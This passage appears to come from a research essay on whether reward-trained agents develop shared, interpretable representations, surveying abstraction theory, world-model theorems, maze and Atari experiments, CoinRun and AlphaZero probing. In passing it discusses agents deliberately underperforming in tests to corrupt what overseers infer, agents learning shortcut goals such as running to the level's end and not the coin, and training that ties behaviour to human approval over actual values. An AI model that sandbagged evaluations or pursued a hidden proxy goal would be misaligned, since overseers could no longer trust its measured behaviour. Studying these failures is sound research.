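Two chess players are a simple counterexample to the fourth step, since they may understand a position in exactly the same way while each tries to beat the other. For a reinforcement learner, the world model is the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is a separate function, so two agents can share the same P while one maximises R and the other maximises −R.

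Suppose two agents each decide once whether to close a flood barrier. Both correctly predict that the town will flood with probability 0.01 if they close it and 0.40 if they leave it open. Agent A loses a point if the town floods, and agent B gains one.

| Action | Predicted chance of flood | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the barrier | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Leave it open | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

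Agent A closes the barrier and agent B leaves it open. Both need an accurate concept of a flood, and an interpreter could find that concept in the same place in each network. The networks might differ only in the sign of the one weight that turns the predicted chance of a flood into a value.

Similarity scores would not reflect even that difference. They depend on inner products, which stay the same when every vector's sign is reversed, because ⟨−f(x), −f(y)⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩. In the table, the product of the two values is 0.004 for both agents. Comparing the activations that hold these values would therefore give a perfect similarity score, even though one agent prevents floods and the other causes them.

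If the agents made a longer series of decisions, their values would no longer be exact opposites, because each agent's estimates would assume its own later choices. If the agents learned from scratch, their world models might also differ, since B would seldom see what happens when the barrier closes. The example fits best when both agents start from the same pretrained model.

Convergence could still help someone find a goal. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its world model, so an agent that maximises the number of paperclips must represent paperclips somehow. If agents share concepts, an interpreter knows roughly what a goal could be about and can look for the concepts that affect how an agent ranks its options. The interpreter would still have to trace that effect in each agent. There may also be no single place to look, because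 a goal can exist only as a pattern in what a system does over many steps. A goal's meaning could also change after someone has found it. The essay imagines a system that is safe as long as it respects human beings, but that later revises its world model and no longer has the category "human beings".

### Human values as part of the vocabulary

A more hopeful reply is that human values may be a natural abstraction. If so, a capable model would represent them whatever its own goals were, and developers could try to make it act on them. Wentworth's estimates for predictive models depend on this possibility.

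A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that an AI that has to predict people should represent their values fairly explicitly, because people behave enough like agents with goals that modelling those goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. The commenter adds that this gives little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble human values. Researchers could still benefit by extracting a good description of human values from the model.

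Yudkowsky objects that human values are heavily reflective. Much of what people value concerns their own experience, such as pain or delight, or control over their own future. An AI without those experiences may draw the boundaries of such concepts differently. The reply in the discussion is that a person could learn what an alien species values by studying it, without sharing its feelings. That seems right for predicting behaviour in familiar situations, but it is less certain for situations no human has faced, where there is no behaviour to predict and the AI has to extend the concept by itself.

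A predictive model would also contain several concepts close to human values. People pursue some things, say they value others, and approve of still others when they rate an AI's answers. A good predictor of people needs all three concepts because they affect behaviour in different ways. Reward based on human ratings fits the concept of approval at least as well as the concept of values, so training could easily tie the model's behaviour to approval instead, even if both concepts were perfectly readable.

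Wentworth makes the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions. If true, this would help even if values themselves are not natural abstractions. The online explainer *what is the natural abstractions hypothesis* suggests that it could make the values built on those things easier to find.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth are closer on the fourth step than on the second. Yudkowsky separately doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI at a goal its builders choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept, and he guesses that more of their disagreement lies there. Wentworth does not expect this kind of training to do so either. He hopes instead that researchers will learn to find the part of a system that searches for plans and redirect it at a concept they have identified. That would require human-like concepts in the system, tools that can find them, and an understanding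 of how the system uses a concept as a goal.

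## What does maximising reward require a network to represent?

Reward depends on what an agent does, so an agent loses no reward by ignoring differences between states that never affect which action is best. Researchers call this state abstraction. A function φ assigns each state s to an abstract state φ(s), and the agent treats all states with the same φ(s) as one. Usually several ways of merging states preserve full reward, so reward alone doesn't push every successful agent towards the same one. Which ways preserve it depends on the goals and conditions in training.

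Reward does not penalise an agent for keeping distinctions it never uses. In *The Value of Abstraction*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) attribute the pressure to merge states to limits on memory, computation and experience. In their example, a hiker heading back to camp thinks in terms of being west of the river and ignores individual trees, because planning over a few broad locations takes much less thought. They also warn that a drive for simplicity alone would merge everything into one state, which cannot support good decisions. Reward counters that drive only for distinctions that affect the score.

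### Three ways to merge states

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, set out three standards for treating states as equivalent. The strictest is bisimulation. Two states s and t are bisimilar if every action a earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same chance of leading into each group C of bisimilar states:

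r(s, a) = r(t, a) and Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′), where both sums run over the states s′ in C.

Suppose a warehouse robot works on red floors and blue floors, and the colour affects neither its movements nor its score. Bisimulation merges the two versions of each position, although a network that had to predict the camera image would need to distinguish them. Bisimulation would also merge situations with and without a bystander if the bystander never affected the robot's movements or its score.

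An MDP homomorphism (MDP stands for Markov decision process) allows more merging, because it compares states after relabelling the actions. It uses a symmetry g, which sends each state s to g(s) and each action a to g(a) and preserves both transitions and rewards:

P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), g(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a)).

Policy symmetry ignores consequences altogether. It merges any two states in which a given policy chooses the same action.

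### A grid of four cells

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left cell of a two-by-two grid, and the goal is the top right cell. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It scores a point for every step that ends in the goal cell, and later points count for less. Its best plan is to reach the goal in two moves and stay there by moving into a wall.

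| What the representation must support | Cells it can merge | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next observation, if every cell looks different | None | 4 |
| Bisimulation | None | 4 |
| An MDP homomorphism | Top left with bottom right | 3 |
| One fixed optimal policy | Bottom left, bottom right and top right, where the policy is "up" | 2 |

Bisimulation cannot merge the top-left and bottom-right cells, because moving right scores a point from the top left but not from the bottom right. Halvagal and colleagues show, for a grid of this kind, that the two cells become equivalent if one reflects the grid across its diagonal and swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". Both can then be treated as a cell one step from the goal.

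A single narrow reward can prevent representations from converging because more than one policy can be optimal. Here, the agent can begin by moving up or right. An agent that prefers "up" can group three cells together and leave top left by itself, while an agent that prefers "right" can leave bottom right by itself. Both earn the maximum reward, but they agree about only two of the six pairs of cells. They both group bottom left with top right and separate top left from bottom right.

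### When the goal moves

Now suppose the goal is sometimes top right and sometimes top left, and the agent can see which.

| Cell | Best moves, goal top right | Best moves, goal top left |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up or right | Up |
| Bottom right | Up | Up or left |
| Top left | Right | Up or left |
| Top right | Up or right | Left |

While the goal stayed in one place, bottom left and top right could share the instruction "up". When the goal is at top left, the agent must separate them, because bottom left requires "up" and top right requires "left". The homomorphism can no longer merge top left with bottom right either, because when top left is the goal, bottom right is two steps away. A single grouping that respects the symmetries of both tasks must therefore keep all four cells separate.

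Maximising reward requires less than that. An agent that knows the goal and its own row can always act optimally by moving up from the bottom row and then towards the goal's side. Another agent could do equally well by tracking the goal and its column instead. Adding the second goal rules out the old groupings, but the agents can still represent their positions differently.

Suppose the task is changed further so that hitting a wall loses the agent a point, the agent can also wait, and the goal can be in any cell. For each cell, there is then a goal that makes it the only cell where waiting is best, so any grouping that serves every goal must keep all four cells separate.

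An agent can merge a group of situations without losing reward if, for each goal and condition it faces, at least one action is best in all of those situations. Otherwise, merging them reduces reward, unless the agent never reaches some of them or can tell them apart from memory. A narrow reward breaks convergence because many different groupings satisfy this rule. Varied goals and changing conditions restore convergence to the extent that they eliminate the alternative groupings, which is the multitask argument applied to reward. The number of goals matters less than whether they require different actions. A thousand goals would eliminate no groupings if "up" were always the best action for all of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test.

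A network can also avoid representing the cells at all. If it receives the goal and the cell together, it can map the 16 combinations directly to the five actions. It needs a separate representation of the cell only if it must encode its position before it receives the goal, or reuse that encoding when the goal changes. A model that receives its instructions first may therefore be under less pressure to represent its state separately than the number of goals suggests.

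### When the agent has to infer the conditions

Sometimes an agent cannot tell from its current observation which conditions apply. A delivery robot may need to turn left at a junction if a bridge ahead is closed and right if it is open, though the junction looks the same in both cases. The robot can choose well only if its memory contains some earlier clue about the bridge.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a version of this. They consider two environments in which good policies pass through the same state, but the good actions there do not overlap. Let ρ be the smallest probability with which a near-optimal policy reaches that state, let Δ be the least that a wrong action there costs, and let ε be how far the agent falls short of the best possible value. If the agent arrives at time t in one environment and time u in the other, the distributions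 of its memory states on arrival must differ by at least

1 − ε/(ργᵗΔ) − ε/(ργᵘΔ),

where γ discounts later rewards. The difference is on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If every near-optimal policy reaches the junction, discounting is negligible, a wrong turn costs one point and the robot falls short by 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8.

The result holds for any kind of memory, but it shows only that the memory states differ. Someone inspecting the robot might find two different patterns without learning that they concern a bridge. Yamin and colleagues prove separately that a decoder for the local dynamics exists if the memory can also predict the value of a rich enough set of additional one-step goals. An agent that only chose the correct turn need not meet that condition.

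### The world-model theorems

Several theorems go further and show that sufficiently capable agents must encode a model of their environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that cope with changes in the environment. A causal model here is a graph of which variables directly cause which others, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

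- The decision does not affect the environment on the way to the payoff, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The agent's expected payoff stays within δ of the best possible under every local intervention on the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that looks only at that variable's own value, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a constant.

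For almost all environments of this kind, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model becomes exact as δ falls to zero, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, and an experimenter makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent switches its bet when that total passes 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.375, p is 0.2. Enough experiments of this sort recover the whole graph, including variables the agent never observes.

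Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead and allow the agent to affect its surroundings. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It must achieve every one with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

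|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. To estimate how often a robot's attempts to open a door succeed, for example, an experimenter makes it commit to either at most k successes in 100 attempts or more than k. A competent robot switches its choice when k is near the typical number of successes, so a switch at about k = 30 implies a success rate of about 0.3.

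For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. But the bound is weak for rare events. When n is 51, the error for a transition of probability 0.01 may be 0.02, so the agent need not know that the event is possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the next state needs no world model.

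Perfect consistency does not seem essential. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, when average performance was good. Nayebi requires a limit on average regret rather than competence at every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe, and requires competence at far fewer goals.

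These extensions do not cover the way developers usually reward a language model for solving mathematics problems. Each action adds a token to the text, so the transition function is trivial and a model of it would contain no information about mathematics. The text also never returns to an earlier state, which violates an assumption of the 2025 theorem. The result is more relevant to agents that run programs or control machines, because they have to predict how their surroundings will respond.

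### Why encoding a model does not make it legible

In these theorems, an agent "encodes" a model of its environment if someone could compute the model from the agent's policy. Suppose an agent were an enormous table that listed an action for every combination of history and goal. If it performed well enough, the 2025 theorem would apply to it, and someone could compute from the table how the environment works, even though no entry would describe a consequence of any action.

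Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. Their method also takes the set of states as given, so it can estimate how often a door opens only because the experimenter already has the concept of an open door. Finding out which concepts the agent itself uses is the harder part of interpretability, and the method does not do this. The experimenter also supplies the agent's goal, so the recovered model would not reveal any other aim.

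Nayebi's work comes closer to a convergence theorem for reward. If two agents keep only the distinctions they need, and their average regret on a family of prediction tasks approaches zero, they agree on the distinctions that matter for those tasks, up to an invertible recoding. The tasks are bets, and the guarantees apply where one side is clearly better. The two agents in the grid, by contrast, could differ because some moves were equally good. An invertible recoding can be any one-to-one relabelling, even a scrambled one, so Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection to natural abstractions applies here too.

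The theorems offer a way to learn what an agent knows from its choices alone, even when its activations are unreadable or unavailable. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently robust controller. That would be valuable for a system such as a fusion reactor controller, where people can name and adjust the relevant variables, but it is less promising where nobody knows what the variables are. The method also assumes that the agent is competently pursuing the goals it is given, so an agent that deliberately did badly in tests could make the recovered model wrong.

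### Why a general agent may still use narrow representations

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, argues that a general-purpose agent needs many small representations rather than one complete one. A general-purpose robot needs rich senses and fine motor control because it cannot know in advance which tasks it will face. This makes each task too complicated unless the robot can reduce it to the right terms. The chess program AlphaZero receives the board as an eight-by-eight array and chooses among legal moves. A robot playing chess sees coloured pixels and controls joints, so it has to construct something like that array for itself, whatever the lighting, the camera angle or the style of the pieces. Konidaris concludes that general intelligence requires the ability to form a representation specific to each problem.

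This is compatible with the world-model theorems, which concern everything an agent's policy encodes across all its goals, whereas Konidaris is concerned with what the agent uses during one task. An agent could retain a broad model of the world and use only a small part of it at any moment, so an overseer who looked at its activations during a chess game might find only a representation of chess. That representation would be familiar, because people also reduce a chessboard to its position. But for tasks that people have never formulated, the agent might construct an abstraction that nobody has a name for.

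How useful a small representation is for later tasks depends on what it must preserve. Lehnert, Littman and Frank, in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (2020), compare two kinds in a three-by-three grid, where an agent earns a point by moving right from the middle column into the right column. "Move right" is an optimal choice everywhere, so a representation that only has to maximise reward can merge all nine cells into one. A representation that has to predict rewards needs three groups, one for each column. For any sequence of actions a₁, …, a_t, it must satisfy

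E[(R₁, …, R_t) | s, a₁, …, a_t] = E[(R₁, …, R_t) | φ(s), a₁, …, a_t],

which means that the abstract state predicts the sequence of rewards as well as the full state does. The one-group version fails this test. On average over the cells, moving right earns a third of a point, and the agent cannot tell when the point will come.

In simulations, Lehnert and colleagues found that reward-predictive representations helped agents learn new tasks even when both the rewards and the effects of actions had changed, while reward-maximising ones did not. This advantage depends on the tasks sharing the same underlying structure. If the agent earned the point for entering the middle column, grouping positions into the three columns would still be enough, but putting them all in a single group would not. If it earned the point for entering the top row, grouping by column would not help either. The result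 favours training objectives that include prediction, but outcome-based reinforcement learning does not require an agent to predict rewards in this detail.

One could try to avoid choosing by learning a single representation that serves every possible reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) analyses a leading method of this kind, forward-backward representation learning. The method trains vectors that describe which future states and actions are likely to follow from a given state and action, then combines them with a reward to produce a policy. The paper proves that an exact version needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 16 for the four-cell grid with four moves. With fewer, the errors in predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. A reward function can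 assign a separate number to each of the 16 pairs, so if the method compresses those numbers into 15 or fewer, it cannot distinguish some nonzero reward from no reward at all. Multiplying that reward by a large number also multiplies the error.

Adding more goals has limited benefits for convergence. If an agent had to serve every conceivable reward, it would have to retain everything about how its actions affect the world. Agents would then agree only because none of them could discard anything, and their agreement would not help identify the compact concepts that an overseer could use. Practical systems serve a limited range of rewards and make compromises outside it. These systems can work well. Zheng and colleagues report that, across ten control domains, their simplified method improved average performance on new rewards by 24 per cent over the original method, without further training.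 But what these systems' representations discard depends on the rewards their designers had in mind.

### Simplicity and shortcuts

When several policies earn similar rewards, a bias towards simplicity may determine which one a network learns. Huh and colleagues describe this bias as one of the pressures that push networks towards a shared model of reality. However, their argument is about networks that have to fit varied data. When a network is trained to maximise reward, the simplest policy that performs well enough may ignore most of the world.

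In the four-cell grid with its goal at top right, an agent could choose "up" or "right" at random in every cell. It would always reach the goal eventually without needing any information about its position. If each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 10 per cent, this policy scores about 9 per cent less than the best policy from the starting cell. A learner that gives some weight to simplicity might well adopt the random policy for a while.

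Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, describe this trade-off mathematically. They measure a policy's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, λ is low if many nearby settings of the network's weights work equally well, and high if the weights need precise tuning. In an idealised form of learning, the solution that prevails after n attempts is the one with the lowest value of

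nG + λ log n,

where G is its regret, the average reward it loses compared with the best policy. The first term grows faster, so a simple policy with higher regret can prevail early and give way to a more complex one later. Suppose a shortcut has λ = 30 and loses 0.1 points per attempt, while the full solution has λ = 80 and loses nothing. The change comes after about 4,200 attempts. If the shortcut loses only 0.01 points, it comes after about 55,000. If the shortcut loses nothing, the change never comes.

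They tested the idea with a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the rest. In a typical sequence, the network first moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top left region and take the cheese if it was on the way, and later learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose. Placing the cheese at random more often increased the incentive to abandon the early policies, as varying the goal had in the smaller grid.

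The formula applies to an idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open exactly how it relates to ordinary training. The experiment is very small, but it supports the view that training on reward favours simple policies first, and that policies reflecting the true structure replace them only when ignoring that structure loses enough reward. In the final stage of every run, the complexity estimate fell gradually while the behaviour hardly changed. The network's weights were still moving towards a different implementation of the same policy, so a network's internal form can keep changing while its reward stays steady.

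Simplicity bias could even make agents more alike without making them represent the world more fully. If the cheese were always in the corner, two separately trained networks might both learn to go up and left. Their representations could match closely without either network needing to represent the cheese.

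## What do agents trained from scratch on reward represent?

Agents that learn a task from reward alone can perform it equally well yet represent it differently. The evidence comes from mazes, video games and chess, with networks far smaller than current language models. These agents are still useful for testing convergence because they start from random weights and never read human text, so they cannot have copied human concepts from it.

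### One maze, two groupings

Halvagal and colleagues tested whether the method of learning from reward affects which situations an agent treats as alike. They trained two networks on a copy of a labyrinth that neuroscientists had built for mice, in which reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. The networks had identical layers up to the output and received the same overhead images, and both learned to solve the maze consistently.

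The first network was trained with DQN (deep Q-network), a value-based method. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The second was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that turned out well. PPO also estimates values, but only to make those adjustments less noisy.

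Halvagal and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of the network's activations for every pair of positions in the maze, then averaged the scores for each of two kinds of pair. Symmetric pairs are positions that become equivalent once the moves are relabelled, such as matching junctions on two branches that are equally far from the goal. Same-action pairs are positions with the same best move.

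After training, the DQN network gave symmetric pairs similar activations but did not do so for same-action pairs. The PPO network did the reverse.

The two kinds of pair overlap little enough for this contrast to be meaningful. Out of 1,000 pairs of positions, about 24 are symmetric, 300 share a best action, and about 15 belong to both groups. This means 62 per cent of symmetric pairs share a best action, which could explain the slight similarity that DQN showed for same-action pairs. The overlap can't explain PPO's result, because only 5 per cent of same-action pairs are symmetric.

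The learning methods may explain this result. DQN has to produce accurate values, and symmetric positions in this maze have the same value. PPO mainly has to produce the right action. It used the same internal layers to choose actions and estimate values, but its value estimates were less accurate than DQN's and seem to have had little influence on those layers. The experiment cannot show whether DQN learned the symmetry itself or only how much reward to expect from each position, because the two coincide in this maze.

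This is direct evidence that equal success on a task does not produce equal representations, even in networks of the same design. Under the multitask argument, though, convergence should be weakest in a case like this, with one maze and one goal. Halvagal and colleagues measured groupings within each network but did not compute a similarity score between the two networks, so it is unknown how large the difference is on the usual scale.

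### Whether the learning method is the cause

DQN and PPO also differ in how they gather experience. DQN learns from a store of old attempts, while PPO learns only from attempts by its current policy. To test whether this difference or the learning objective explained the results, Halvagal and colleagues trained Deep SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from its current policy as PPO does. They trained it in a smaller maze with four choices and retrained the other two agents there. Deep SARSA grouped positions by symmetry, like DQN, which suggests that the learning objective matters more than the source of the data.

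The control is imperfect because some of Deep SARSA's grouping of symmetric positions could come from extra reward the researchers gave it to help it learn. That reward was based on distance from the goal, which is the same for symmetric positions.

The pattern was weaker in CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in the table-tennis game Pong. Nobody has worked out all the symmetries of these games, so Halvagal and colleagues compared each situation with its mirror image. Only DQN represented mirror images as more alike than random pairs, and in Pong the difference was slight. Both methods grouped situations by action in CartPole, but in Pong only PPO did, and only in layers close to the output.

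Halvagal and colleagues describe their findings as an initial characterisation. They tested few learning methods and used only cosine similarity. Their approach assumes that each observation reveals the full state, which is not true in most real settings. They also have no theory that predicts which symmetries a given method will encode.

### Effects on learning a new game

An agent that represents the structure of its environment might learn a related task faster than one that represents only which action to take. Halvagal and colleagues tested this on Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, three Atari games with mirror symmetry. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer and trained it on another. The table compares each agent's average score at the end with that of an agent trained only on the second game.

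| Second game | First game | DQN, second game only | DQN, both games | PPO, second game only | PPO, both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
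| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

Earlier training on another game raised DQN's score in five of the six cases and PPO's in one. DQN's one clear failure was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, whose mirror symmetry runs in a different direction from that of Space Invaders. This fits the idea that DQN carried the symmetry over between games.

The evidence is thin, however. Each result averages three training runs, and four of DQN's five gains are smaller than the standard deviation of its score without earlier training. When agents trained on the first game for 200 million steps, the earlier training mostly made no difference or did harm. The researchers also note that they found only a correlation. A causal test would be to force PPO to encode the symmetry and check whether it then transfers better.

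Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods such as PPO when they train language models with reinforcement learning, so PPO's behaviour is more relevant to these models. If PPO also organises large models' representations around actions, training on reward would shift them away from representing how the environment works. But language models start reinforcement learning with a great deal of structure from pretraining, which the maze agents did not have.

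### The same maze as text

Halvagal and colleagues also described a 15-junction version of the maze in words to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, and recorded its activations for different starting points. They did not train it on the maze. They wrote out the same map in six ways and numbered the junctions at random so that the numbers contained no information about the layout.

In every prompt format, the model represented junctions with the same best move as similar. It also clearly represented symmetric junctions as similar when the prompt drew the maze as a tree in text characters, and did so to a lesser extent when the prompt listed the connections in order from the root. When the list was shuffled, its representations of symmetric junctions were hardly more alike than those of any two junctions at the same depth.

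A single measurement may misrepresent a language model, because the grouping can change with the prompt while the weights stay the same. To find out whether reinforcement learning removed a structure, a researcher would have to compare the models on several descriptions of the same problem.

### Varied levels and readable features

The maze experiments varied the learning method and kept the task fixed. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did the opposite in *Understanding RL Vision*. They used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level's layout at random, so researchers can control how varied the training is.

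To find features, researchers calculated how much each activation in a middle layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success, then combined these contributions into a few directions. In an agent trained on many different levels, some directions responded to coins, some to saws and some to enemies moving left.

The researchers checked the saw feature by editing the network so that later layers ignored it. Saws then killed the agent in 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent, and other failures hardly changed, so the agent was using the feature. But when the researchers left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, saws killed the agent in 32.20 per cent of levels. The agent must have had other ways of detecting saws that the analysis had missed.

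Hilton and colleagues then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers separately judged eight features of each agent. They counted a feature as interpretable if it consistently responded to the same objects and affected the estimate of success in a sensible way. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
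|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of the levels they had trained on, so their training reward barely reflected these differences. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

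Hilton and colleagues use these results to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. Without that variety, an agent can memorise, so it does not need to learn features that work in new situations. They do not expect variety to be enough in every case, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

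The differences between layers fit the idea that diversity matters at each level of abstraction. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the readable features were in the layer that detects objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular combinations of colours. Its rules are also few and simple, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. But a standard method of visualising features still failed when the researchers generated the characters and objects at random too. They suggest that an agent can solve the game with simple visual shortcuts however varied the game looks, so diversity may need to be judged by what the task requires.

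The ratings were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

With 3,000 training levels, the agents completed 90 per cent of new levels, although only about a third of their features made sense to the raters. An overseer therefore could not have inferred from good performance on new levels that the network was readable.

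The CoinRun agents were trained with PPO, the same method used to train the maze agents that grouped positions by action, yet their middle layer represented recognisable objects. The two findings are compatible, because a network can detect objects in its middle layers and organise its later layers around actions. In Pong, grouping by action appeared only near the output, which fits this explanation.

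### The coin and the end of the level

Variety helps only if it separates the intended rule from the shortcuts. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, next to a long wall, so an agent that goes for the coin and one that runs to the end earn the same reward on every level.

Langosco and colleagues later trained agents on the ordinary game and then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned a shortcut in place of the intended goal. Testing them on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this, however many levels were used.

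For the same reason, training on 100,000 levels does not rule out the shortcut. The levels vary in layout, but the coin is in the same place in all of them. As in the grid with several goals, the number of situations matters less than whether they require different actions.

Readable features may not reveal the shortcut either. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, an agent's estimate of success should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both networks would give the same estimate on every training level, but their estimates would differ if someone separated the coin from the wall.

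Their own agent had a clear coin feature that raised its estimate of success. An interpreter who saw this might conclude that the agent was trying to reach the coin, when the coin might only indicate that the end of the level was near. The interpreter could make this mistake even though the feature is easy to find and matches a human concept. Moving the coin is a much better test of the agent's goal, but someone has to think of the possibility that the agent is only heading for the end of the level.

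### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

Chess allows a more demanding comparison with people, who have spent centuries developing concepts for it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network receives a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and training adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and to predict who won.

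McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network's activations. These included the concepts the chess program Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, such as king safety and mobility (roughly, how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 more specific concepts, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of activations. A penalty forced most of the weights to zero, so the probe could use only a small part of the network.

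The probe's simplicity matters because a chess position determines every one of these concepts, so a powerful enough probe could compute them from the board alone. If a simple probe succeeds on the activations but does worse on the raw board, AlphaZero has probably made the concept easier to extract.

Many concepts passed this test. For example, McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from the middle layers with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The network also contained information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it was computing at least one move ahead even without the search. The researchers also worked out how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of the result, and the values approached those ordinarily taught to chess players.

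The probes did badly on several concepts that concern pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be a fault of the method, because a board usually has many pawns and the penalty discourages probes from using information spread over many squares. Other concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in early layers and harder to read in later ones, so someone who checked only the last layer would have missed them. AlphaZero may have used these concepts in a calculation and then discarded them, or stored them in a form that the probe could not read.

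A successful probe does not establish that AlphaZero uses a concept, because the network might represent something else that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe was far too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network has to anticipate such captures, whereas Stockfish leaves them to its search, so their evaluations differ systematically in these positions even though they usually agree.

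The study also compared separate training runs. Human concepts emerged at similar times and in similar layers in a second run, but AlphaZero did not always settle on the same moves. Against the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave one standard reply probabilities of 92.8 and 88.9 per cent. The other two gave it 5.5 and 7.7 per cent and preferred another reply. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good. Agents can therefore develop much the same human concepts and still adopt different policies, although McGrath and colleagues did not directly measure how similar the runs' activations were.

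AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that human-like concepts can arise without human data, but it is less clear how far this supports convergence under outcome-based reward in general. AlphaZero received the board in human terms, with separate grids for kings, queens and each other piece type, so it never had to discover what the pieces were. It was also trained to predict the game's result from every position sampled, which is closer to prediction than rewarding only the final score. And people invented many chess concepts in order to win, so they and AlphaZero were solving the same problem under the same rules.

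### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

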